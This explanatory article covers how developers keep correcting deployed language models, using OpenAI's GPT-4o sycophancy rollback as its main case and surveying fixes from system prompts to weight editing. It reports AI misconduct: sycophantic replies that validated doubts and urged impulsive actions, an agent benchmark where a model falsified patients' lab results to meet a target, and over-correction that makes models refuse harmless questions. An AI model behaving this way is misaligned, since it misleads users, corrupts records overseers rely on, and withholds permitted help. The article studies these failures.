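# Continuous correction of deployed AI models: why fixes need ongoing human effort and how their cost grows

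## What is continuous correction, and why does it not end at release?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all run on such models. In continuous correction, staff repeatedly find faults in a model that people are already using, trace them, fix them and check that nothing else broke. A fault is a lasting flaw in the system, such as a habit of flattering users. A failure is one occasion when the fault produces a wrong or harmful result, such as a reply that praises a hopeless business plan. One fault can cause millions of failures in a week, or none for months if nobody asks a question that triggers it.

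The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science behind AI risks, divides the development of an AI system into six stages, the last of which is monitoring and updating after release. The earlier stages end when, for example, a team completes a dataset, a training run stops or a product launches, but monitoring and updating have no finishing point, partly because of how developers make these models.

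### How a language model is built

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions. If an online shop charges the wrong rate of tax, someone finds the line of code that holds the rate and changes it. A language model has code too, but the code mostly describes how to run a network of simple processing units, and the model's behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between those units. These strengths are numbers called weights, and an algorithm, not a person, sets them during training. The algorithm compares the model's output with an example, adjusts the weights slightly so that the next output is closer, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

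Training starts with pre-training, in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has not been trained to answer people.

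Post-training shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's method. Engineers start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores come from different reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, or safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

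Developers have to decide how much each signal counts. In the simplest case the total score is a weighted sum,

R = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ,

where each r is one signal's score for a response and each a is the importance that developers give to that signal. Training pushes the model towards whatever makes R large, whether or not that is what the developers had in mind.

Developers therefore have only indirect control over a model's behaviour. They can change the training examples, the reward signals or their relative importance, and train again, or they can act from outside the weights with a written instruction or a filter. They cannot stop a model flattering users by deleting a line of code, because no single line produces the flattery. Further training shifts many weights at once, and the same weights take part in many behaviours, so engineers have to run the model to learn what a change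 did. Pre-training is expensive, so developers rarely start over. Most updates keep the pre-trained model and repeat some of the post-training, so they also keep whatever the earlier stages put there.

### The correction cycle

Continuous correction is a repeating cycle of six steps: detect, diagnose, fix, test for regressions, release and monitor. Detection can start with a complaint, a pattern in user ratings, an automated scan of conversations or a staff member who notices something odd. Engineers then look for the cause in the training data, the reward signals or the software around the model. The fix may be a patch (a limited change meant to correct one behaviour), another round of post-training, or a rollback to an earlier version. Before release, testers look for regressions, which are things that work less well than they did before the update. Monitoring the new version after release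 begins the next round of detection.

Most of the testing consists of evaluations, which are repeatable tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. In spring 2025 OpenAI ran four kinds of check on a new version. Offline evaluations scored it on fixed sets of questions in areas such as maths, coding and chat. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with the harm a malicious user might do. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which they called a "vibe check". In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with everyone else's. For its most advanced models it added red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model fail.

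### One full cycle: GPT-4o in April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. After launching it in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Each update combined smaller changes that teams had tested separately. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

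Engineers built many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users preferred the replies of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

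The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone was less happy. One member told the reporters that HH "felt off" because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in over-the-top language. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, during hands-on testing, though some testers had felt that the behaviour was slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss that problem. The launch process contained no test for sycophancy, according to both accounts, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

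OpenAI had good evaluation scores and a favourable A/B test, and it launched the update despite experts' misgivings. The update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by the next day. Complaints began immediately. When one user asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

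Late on Sunday night, OpenAI engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, published the text from before and after. The engineers had replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old instruction had not caused the problem. The new prompt was a stopgap that softened the behaviour while engineers prepared a full rollback. They began the rollback on Monday, and it took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

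OpenAI did most of the diagnosis afterwards. Its early assessment was that the changes, harmless individually, had together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, so the frank reply wins. A thumbs-up signal is then added with a weight of 0.6, and it gives the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The frank reply now totals 0.8 + 0.30 = 1.10 and the flattering reply 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14, so training rewards flattery even though the primary signal hasn't changed. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback, which is consistent with this explanation. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the contribution of each change, so the explanation is plausible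 but only partly tested.

The rollback did not remove the fault either. It returned users to GG, a version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also too sycophantic. OpenAI could have gone back to an older, more balanced version, but it kept GG because it did not want to lose that update's gains in maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though they do not tie each case to one version of the model.

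OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test results look good. The company also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add a sycophancy evaluation, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

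None of this eliminated sycophancy. A fault can persist even after a company has identified it, measured it and trained against it for years. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully fixing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. But in May 2026, when its sycophancy test was about four years old, Anthropic published figures on its own model, which Willison quoted. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 38% of those about spirituality.

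### Why the need for correction comes back

Remaining faults are one reason to keep correcting a model after release, but other reasons would apply even if the model had been flawless when it was released.

A deployed model can lose accuracy even though its weights stay the same, because the world changes. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, gives two examples in *Developing AI Products Part 5*. A model that estimates electricity demand from past records loses accuracy as climate change brings weather unlike anything in those records. Engineers call this change in the inputs data drift. A model that predicts house prices from floor area becomes inaccurate under inflation, because the same house now sells for a different price. This is concept drift, a change in the relation between the input and the correct answer.

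People also find new uses for a product. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted that many users had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. This change in use made flattery a more serious fault, since it is a nuisance in a reply about a spreadsheet but can be dangerous in a reply to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication.

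Attackers adapt as well: when developers close one way round a model's safeguards, people who want to misuse the model look for another.

Tests and monitoring both have blind spots, and a team cannot easily list what it has not thought to test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet looking through conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The first warning came in March, when the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, received a run of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them.

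A model may also need correction because someone redefines what counts as a fault, even if the model and the world stay the same. In Ng's example, a camera system flags construction workers who spend more than five seconds in a dangerous area without a hard hat. If the safety rule drops to three seconds, the system is no longer correct. With chatbots, different groups of users can hold different standards at the same time. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after paying customers complained that they missed its warmth. When announcing that the model would be permanently retired from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) put its remaining daily users at 0.1% of the total. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could still be about 100,000 people and described them as in revolt, in part over the newer model's colder personality. The warmth they were defending closely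 resembled the trait that had forced the earlier rollback. Commercial pressure also favored this warmth. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Finally, a new model generation can bring old faults back, because developers train a new model and test whether the good behaviour reappeared instead of carrying over each fix. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 simulated workplace tasks in which an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step work with software tools, is under pressure to hit a target and can do so by breaking a rule. In one task the agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but the database holds only 30 who are eligible;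 one model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. The researchers tested nine models and their predecessors from the same product families. The share of runs with deliberate misconduct fell in five families and rose in four. It rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. Only these two changes in the rate were clearly larger than sampling noise, although the misconduct became measurably less severe in three other families. Because this is a stress test, the percentages are a poor guide to how often misconduct happens in daily use, but they are useful for comparing generations, since each pair faced identical tasks.

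Other measurements point the same way:

- *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) covers automated attacks on Google's Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. With three runs per model, the researchers treat the direction of these changes as suggestive only.
- In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of AI-written code, the gap between code that works and code that is also secure widened in the middle versions of three model families and had narrowed again by the newest. The widening showed up when each model had 50 attempts at a task and not when it had one.
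- *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) shows that an update can raise average accuracy and still break individual cases that used to work. No single warning sign, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, picked out the broken cases across all the kinds of task.

A business that has built a product on someone else's model therefore has to retest it at every update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that grade search results and concluded that a newer version is not a drop-in replacement, since the newer versions got some judgements wrong that the older ones had got right. Providers publish release notes but rarely disclose regressions, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), so their customers tend to discover the effects after the update.

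### The older idea of software maintenance

Programmers had terms for much of this decades before language models. Swanson (1976), in *The Dimensions of Maintenance*, divided work on finished software into three kinds. Corrective maintenance repairs defects, adaptive maintenance keeps a program usable when its surroundings change, and perfective maintenance improves it or adds to it. The current international standard, as outlined by Bernstein in *The Maintenance of Software Products*, adds preventive work on faults that have not yet caused a failure. In a well-known 1978 survey, corrective work made up only 17.4% of maintenance effort, compared with 18.2% for adaptive and 60.3% for perfective work, according to Schach (2003) in *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories*. These figures are survey answers, not measurements, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution.

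The categories fit the GPT-4o case well. The rollback was corrective, but the April update that made it necessary was perfective, meant to make the assistant more pleasant and capable rather than to repair a fault. As long as a company keeps improving its model, it will keep creating problems that need repair.

Meir Lehman, who studied programming at IBM in the late 1960s, went further and argued that change is built into the use of computers. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a blog summary of Lehman's 1980 paper, explains that he classified programs by their relation to the world. Some programs solve a problem with an exact specification and are finished once they are correct. Others, which Lehman called E-programs, mechanise a human or social activity and become part of the world they model. People change what they do because the program exists, and then need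 something different from it. A general-purpose chatbot is a clear example, and the drift of ChatGPT's users towards personal advice is the kind of feedback Lehman described.

Under Lehman's law of continuing change, as quoted in Rickard's *Laws of Software Evolution*, a program in use "undergoes continual change or becomes progressively less useful" until replacing it becomes cheaper than changing it. Under his law of increasing complexity, repeated changes degrade a program's structure and make later changes harder, unless someone does extra work to prevent it. If both laws held for AI models, correction would never end and would take more effort with each round.

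The evidence for Lehman's laws of software evolution is uneven. Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*, reviewed four decades of studies and found steady support for the law of continuing change. But many studies of open-source projects contradicted the law of increasing complexity, and further changes to those programs did not become more difficult. Lehman had worked mainly from one IBM operating system and never specified how to measure complexity, so researchers could disagree about whether the law held. Software history is therefore a good reason to expect that correction will continue, but it doesn't justify assuming that each correction must cost more than the last, which needs separate evidence for AI models.

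Some reasons to worry about the effort that correction takes come from machine learning itself. In 2015, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, applied the idea of technical debt to systems that learn from data. Technical debt is the future work that a team takes on when it chooses a quick solution now, and it builds up if left alone. The paper's central observation was that a learning system mixes all its inputs together, so changing one can alter the importance of every other. The engineers called this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and also applied it to training settings and the choice of data. Changes to learned behaviour are hard to contain because it has few of the firm boundaries that engineers use to separate the parts of an ordinary program.

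Sculley and colleagues also described a problem with correcting a model by adding a second model that learns to compensate for the first one's errors. This is quick and often works, but the second model then depends on those errors. If engineers improve the first model, the second starts compensating for mistakes that no longer occur. With several such layers, a team can reach a deadlock in which improving any single part makes the whole system worse. A filter or standing instruction tuned to one version of a language model can cause the same problem when the next version arrives.

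They argued that tests before release could not settle such matters because the outside world keeps changing, and they recommended live monitoring with automatic responses. They drew on engineering experience at Google with systems much simpler than today's language models, and they did not measure how fast the costs grow. They conceded that technical debt has no strict unit. A team that is still moving quickly may have little of it, or may be accumulating it without having noticed yet.

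## What kinds of fix exist, and how does each work?

Developers can correct a fault by changing the text around a model, the activity inside it, or the weights themselves. Changes to the text are quick and easy to undo, but they leave the fault in the model, so failures return when the new text is missing or has too little effect. Changes to the weights can reach every product built on the model, but they need more testing. A team can use a fast fix to limit the harm while it prepares a slower one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

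### Instructions and filters

The quickest fix is a new instruction in the system prompt. An engineer can write one in minutes, and it applies to every conversation that uses the prompt. How well it works varies widely with the fault and the model. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tested short safety instructions on several small open models. To measure toxic language, they collected 25 replies to each of a set of prompts known to provoke it, and counted a prompt as a failure if any reply was toxic. The instruction "Generate safe responses" lowered the failure rate of Meta's Llama-2 from 99.2% to 83.1%. A similar instruction against gender bias did almost nothing. For harmful requests, an instruction cut the share of unsafe replies from 68% to 28.1% in Llama-3, but only from 70% to 57.4% in Mistral-7B. Newer models probably follow instructions better,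 so the variation matters more than the exact figures.

A filter is a separate program, often a small classifier, that scores a prompt before it reaches the model or a reply before it reaches the user. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the text or substitutes a refusal. LlamaGuard-3, which Arif and colleagues used to judge whether replies were safe, can serve as a filter. If a suitable classifier exists, a team can add it quickly; otherwise someone has to collect and label examples first.

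A filter can miss harmful text or block harmless text, and lowering its threshold for blocking reduces the first error but increases the second. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of these but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Filters also work better for some faults than others. A classifier can learn to recognise instructions for making a weapon, but flattery is harder to detect because praise for a bad business plan looks much like praise for a good one.

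### Revised skills around an agent

Many companies use a model inside an agent that follows written procedures called skills. A skill might list the fields to check on a payslip. Staff can change the agent's behaviour by rewriting the skill, without access to the model's weights.

*ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of this rewriting at BMO Financial Group, a Canadian bank. The bank's agent audits the income documents, tax forms and financial statements that people submit with mortgage applications. When a reviewer flags a wrong decision, the system turns it into a test case. Several runs of a language model each diagnose a batch of failures and propose changes to the skills. The system drops changes that too few runs proposed, merges the rest into one plan, and has a model rewrite the skills.

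ESCROW then tests the rewritten skills on the current cases and on a sample from a store of past failures that earlier rounds had fixed. A new version can go forward only if, in every category c of case,

PR_c(new) ≥ (1 − ε) × PR_c(old),

where PR is the pass rate and ε is a tolerance, normally 5%. The rule covers each category separately because a gain in routine cases could otherwise hide a loss in unusual ones. In one run it rejected four of nine candidate versions whose overall scores had looked good.

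On 210 cases not used in the rewriting, the agent passed 23.3% with skills converted automatically from the bank's policies, 60.0% after experts edited them, and 80.0% after ESCROW revised them. A case counted as passed if at least one of three attempts was right, which is a lenient standard for an audit. The researchers were also testing their own system on their own bank's documents.

The store of past failures made the clearest difference over time. The team replayed four rounds of updates, each with 210 cases from a successive 15-day period. Without the store, the pass rate on cases from all the rounds so far fell from 0.857 to 0.70, because later rewrites undid earlier fixes. With it, the rate stayed near 0.84, and the agent learned new cases about as well as it did without the store. Fixes written in plain language can therefore also interfere with each other, but regular re-checking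 prevents most of the damage. Every candidate has to run through many cases, and Shu and colleagues name this evaluation as the main bottleneck. People still flag the errors, and a compliance officer can review each change by comparing the old and new text before approving it. The fix reaches only agents that use the revised skills.

### Steering internal activations

While a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to them at a chosen layer:

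h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original activations, v is a direction associated with some behaviour, and α sets the strength. To find a direction for flattery, engineers can run the model on pairs of flattering and frank replies and average the difference in activations. A negative α then pushes the model away from flattery. The weights stay the same, and engineers can switch the steering off at any time.

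Steering requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have. It also applies the same adjustment whatever the topic, so an adjustment strong enough to suppress flattery might also suppress deserved praise. Arif and colleagues list further weaknesses, including side effects across the whole model and conflicts between steering directions meant to correct different faults. They were comparing steering with their own proposed method and reported no measurements, so these weaknesses are best treated as plausible risks.

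### Editing a fact in the weights

Direct editing changes a small part of the weights to correct one item, such as an outdated fact. The best-known early methods are ROME, from 2022, and MEMIT, which extended ROME to large batches of facts in 2023. Both first locate a fact in the weights and then edit it.

1. **Locate the layers that carry the fact.** Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block that works somewhat like a lookup table. A pattern of activations, the key, goes in, and the block adds some information, the value, to what the model is computing. ROME's developers scrambled the activations for a subject's name and then restored them at one place at a time, to see where restoring them brought back the right answer.

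2. **Solve for a small weight change.** Let W be the block's output weights, k the key for the subject, and v* a value that makes the model give the new answer. The edited weights must turn k into v* and disturb other keys as little as possible. ROME's solution is

 ΔW = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

 where C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Including C steers the change away from patterns that other text uses often. MEMIT solves a similar problem for many facts together and spreads the change over several layers.

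3. **Check related and unrelated prompts.** Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, give the example of a model that does not know that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. After the edit, testers ask the original question (reliability), a rephrased one such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" (generalisation), and an unrelated one about a London clock tower, whose answer should stay the same (locality). A fourth check, portability, is whether the model can reason from the new fact, for example by naming Coppola's wife.

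Yang and colleagues found that overly easy tests had made editing look close to solved for several years, with reported success rates of about 96%. A common procedure fed the correct answer to the model word by word, so an early mistake could not affect the rest. It also cut the output to the length of the correct answer, so a model could give the right name, continue into nonsense, and still pass. When the researchers let Llama-2 answer freely, six editing methods corrected an average of only 38.5% of the questions it had previously got wrong. ROME corrected 58.5%, while a method called GRACE corrected 1.2%, mainly because the edited model added errors after the right answer.

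An edited model can answer correctly without connecting the new fact to the rest of its knowledge. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) compared the usual test with fact-checking questions about the same edits. On one dataset, a newer method called AlphaEdit scored 86.0 on the usual test and 31.2 on fact-checking. The edited model had often learned a shortcut from a particular prompt to a particular answer.

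### Many edits in sequence

A deployed model keeps needing corrections, so an editing method has to work after hundreds of earlier edits. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on Llama-3 over edit sequences of different lengths. The overall score is the geometric mean of reliability, generalisation and locality, so a method that fails badly on one scores low.

| Edits made | ROME | MEMIT (mass-editing version) | REPAIR |
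|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 120 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

REPAIR continuously corrects its own edits to a model. It stores the edits in copies of one layer's weights, which serve as a side memory, and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each prompt, a router selects either the original weights or a copy. The system tracks how often the edits in each copy fail. When errors pass a threshold, it deletes the worst copy and trains a new one on the failed examples. Performance still declines, but more slowly.

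The scores in the table probably overstate how well the methods work in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues reported a reliability of 0.94 for another method, WISE, after a single edit. Yang and colleagues measured 0.09 for WISE with the same model and dataset when the model answered freely. In their test of long sequences, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, also let models answer freely and found that the scores of ROME and several other methods dropped to near zero over long sequences of edits. AlphaEdit held up better because it restricts each change to directions that have little effect on the knowledge it is meant to preserve. On Llama-3.1 it still reproduced 69.5% of the edited answers, but it scored only 8.6% when a question required reasoning from the new fact.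 Its locality score of 8.4% is harder to interpret, because even an unedited model can score low. A version of Llama trained to reason at length scored only 15.5% on locality before any edits and 8.0% after editing with AlphaEdit.

In models that reason before answering, an edit could make the model produce the right next word, but its reasoning could then return to the old fact or include a made-up explanation connecting the old fact to the new one.

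Ren and colleagues propose a reason why small edits do so much damage. A model's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts them by an amount c in a direction where their usual size is s, the relative change is

R = |c| / s.

When s is tiny, a small shift can be much larger than the normal signal. If T similar edits push in the same direction, the relative change grows to about T × R. In the paper's experiments, larger relative changes were associated with worse results for ROME and MEMIT, but not clearly for AlphaEdit. The paper calls its theory a falsifiable hypothesis, which seems right because it fits some methods better than others.

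Other recent work shows that collapse can be avoided. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied editors that stayed stable over 20,000 edits. These editors keep a running average and spread of the signals behind earlier edits, and use them to rescale each new one. Removing this step made performance collapse immediately. With the step in place, the second half of a sequence of edits went better when the first half had come before it, because the editor had better estimates of the average and spread. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports that another method preserved general knowledge, mathematics and coding better than ROME or MEMIT over 10,000 edits.

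How durable an edit appears depends on what researchers measure. Ma and colleagues count an edit as successful if the model recalls the new fact, recognises paraphrases and keeps unrelated knowledge unchanged. This definition does not cover reasoning from the fact. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested whether edited models could use new facts while following varied instructions. Its method's overall score on Llama-3.1 fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

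For factual updates, storing new facts as text and adding the relevant ones to the prompt is simpler than editing weights and often works better. In a comparison by Ren and colleagues, this approach beat every weight-editing method, and on the reasoning model it scored 45.3% on portability against AlphaEdit's 7.6%. Adding a fact is also quicker than editing weights, but each answer takes longer because the system has to search its store and process more text.

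### Repairing a code model

Editing looks more useful for some practical faults. A model that writes software learns how programming libraries worked when its training data was collected. If a library later drops an option from one of its functions, the model keeps using that option and the code fails. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce ASTRA, a method for repairing such faults, and test it on three models with 622 Python tasks and 708 Rust tasks.

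For each repair, ASTRA receives a description of the library change and one correct solution. It finds the places in the solution where the model favours the wrong symbol, or the right one too weakly. It selects units in the later layers that can shift those choices, calculates one joint change for all of them, and checks the result, repeating for up to ten rounds. Correcting the symbols one at a time did 34.2 percentage points worse because each correction disturbed the others.

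The study also casts doubt on editing a model wherever engineers locate a fault. The units that contributed most to the wrong choice were mostly different from those that an unrestricted repair would change most. On average, only 15–20% of all the units in the two groups were in both.

The models passed 20.1% of the tasks before repair and 66.7% afterwards. With the best competing method, they passed 48.4%. The test prompts did not mention the library change, and each program had to run and pass its tests, which is stricter than matching a few words of an answer. A repair took 2.7 seconds on average. Side effects on unrelated code were small for the two larger models and greater for the smallest.

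But each repair started from the original weights, so the study does not test what happens when hundreds of repairs accumulate in one model. The 2.7 seconds also exclude the time someone needs to notice the failure, write the correct solution and test the repaired model. Gu and colleagues compare a repair to a "hotfix between two retrainings" and say it still needs a regression check. The next section covers PatchBench and a case study at Huawei, which measure the side effects of repairs more closely.

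### A small trained add-on

A team can also leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small extra component. Arif and colleagues' patch is a list of 50 "virtual tokens", strings of numbers that the system places before the user's text. They work like an instruction, but training sets the numbers directly, so they don't have to correspond to any words.

The researchers train the patch in two stages, using a safer reference model as a teacher. They first train the patch to make the faulty model imitate the teacher's replies. They then use direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The teacher supplies the better reply and the faulty model supplies the worse one. The researchers keep only pairs with a clear difference in safety.

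For Llama-2, the patch needed 1,079 examples and about 1.7 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one specialised chip). Another team had used 24,576 preference pairs and about 96 GPU-hours to make the safety-tuned model that served as the teacher. The patch is 4.71 megabytes and the full model is roughly 13 gigabytes, so a customer could download the patch in under a second.

But the patch needs a teacher. If a company has to make its own teacher, one patched model takes 96 + 1.7 = 97.7 GPU-hours, slightly more than using the safety-tuned model directly. Reusing the teacher saves computing. Patching ten models from one teacher would take about 96 + 17 = 113 GPU-hours, compared with 960 for tuning each separately, assuming each model needs a similar amount. Such reuse is realistic, since the researchers found that a teacher from one model family could help patch another. The comparison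 includes computing and downloads but not the staff time needed to find the fault, choose the data and test the result.

The patch greatly reduces Llama-2's toxic rate from nearly 100%, but the size of the reduction varies between experiments. The patched rate is 12.5% in the main results, 18.3% in the experiment with different teachers, and 43% in the experiment that combines patches, so no single figure is reliable.

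Patches for different faults also combined badly. Averaging the toxicity patch with one for gender bias returned the toxic rate to 100%. Training the toxicity patch further on gender bias raised its toxic rate from 43% to 58%, even when half the training examples were still about toxicity. A company that fixes one fault after another would therefore need to retest its old fixes after each new one, as the bank did with its agent's skills.

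A common alternative is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable parts inside the model's layers. In Arif and colleagues' comparison, LoRA reduced toxicity by 73%, slightly more than the patch's 69%, but it slowed the model's replies by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch.

### Further post-training and retraining

Further post-training can change behaviour that a short instruction or a small add-on cannot. For a small model, it may take a day. The safety-tuned Llama-2 took 96 GPU-hours, or about 24 hours on four chips, using a light version that trained 160 million added parameters and left the roughly seven billion original weights fixed. A leading model needs new data, a full round of testing and far more computing. The main danger is that training for one goal weakens what the model learned for another, as happened when GPT-4o became sycophantic.

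The slowest fix is to return to an earlier stage of training. Engineers take a copy of the weights saved before the fault appeared (a checkpoint), change the data or reward signals, and repeat all the training that came after. If the fault comes from the pre-training data, they may have to repeat pre-training, which can take months. Retraining can prevent the model from learning the fault, whereas other fixes counteract something it has already learned. But it also discards any fixes made after the checkpoint, so engineers have to redo and retest them, and the new training run can introduce new faults. A rollback is much faster because it reuses a finished version of the model, but it also brings back that version's faults.

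The table compares the eight fixes. The times are rough estimates except where a study above measured them, and they don't include the time spent finding the fault.

| Fix | Speed | Reach | Durability | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt instruction | Minutes to hours | Every conversation that uses the prompt | Low; the effect varies by fault and model version | Write and test a few sentences |
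| Input or output filter | Hours to weeks | All text that passes through it | Moderate; new wording can evade it | Label examples, set the threshold, review wrong blocks |
| Revised agent skills | Hours to days | Agents that use those skills | Good if each update re-checks past failures | Flag errors, approve changes |
| Activation steering | Hours to days | Every reply while it is on | Tied to one model version | Choose contrasting examples, tune the strength |
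| Direct weight edit | Seconds of computing, then testing | Every product using the edited model, but sometimes only certain questions | Ranges from collapse within about 100 edits to stability over thousands | Supply the correct answer, check for side effects |
| Small trained add-on | About 2 GPU-hours for a small model with a teacher available | One type of fault, wherever the add-on is installed | Moderate; training for a second fault weakens the first fix | Find or build a teacher, select data, test |
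| Further post-training | A day for a small model, weeks for a large one | The whole model | Fairly high, but later training can weaken it | Prepare data and reward signals, run full tests |
| Retraining from an earlier stage | Weeks to months | The whole model and later versions built on it | Highest for the original fault, though new ones can appear | Redo later training, earlier fixes and all tests |

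## Why does fixing one behaviour change others?

Because a language model's behaviours share weights and training data, a change aimed at one usually moves others, sometimes for the better.

A short calculation shows when a change helps or harms. For a behaviour A, let g_A be a list of numbers showing how fast the errors on A rise as each weight rises. Training on A moves the weights a small step the other way, Δθ = −ηg_A, where η sets the size of the step. The errors on another behaviour, B, then change by approximately

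ΔL_B ≈ g_B · Δθ = −η(g_A · g_B),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the two behaviours need the weights to move in similar directions, the sum is positive and B improves as well. If they need opposite movements, B gets worse. Take a toy model with two weights, where g_A = (2, 1), g_B = (−1, 1) and η = 0.1. The step is (−0.2, −0.1), so errors on A fall by about 0.5 and errors on B rise by about 0.1. A real model has billions of weights, and B stands for everything else it does, including things that nobody measures.

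Engineers need different tests for the different side effects of a fix. Over-correction damages harmless behaviour that resembles the fault. For example, a model that has learned to refuse weapon-making requests might also refuse a question about military history. A fix can also weaken a skill that seems unrelated to the fault. Other problems appear only when a team combines several changes that each worked alone.

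### Over-correction near the fault

An invented example shows how over-correction happens. Suppose a model refuses a prompt when its score passes 1. The model adds 0.3 if the prompt mentions a weapon and 0.5 if it shows harmful intent. A request to build a silencer has both features and scores 0.8, so the model answers it. Engineers train the model to refuse the request, and because both features are present, training raises both numbers equally. Raising each by 0.2 brings the request to 1.2, so the model refuses it, but a rewording that doesn't mention a weapon scores only 0.7 and still gets an answer. Raising each by 0.8 brings the reworded request to 1.3, so the model refuses it, but the model also refuses a harmless question about a museum's pistols, which now scores 1.1. An increase of 0.6 would handle all three prompts correctly. With thousands of features and prompts, a setting that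 works for everything may not exist, and engineers can only look for one if they also test harmless prompts.

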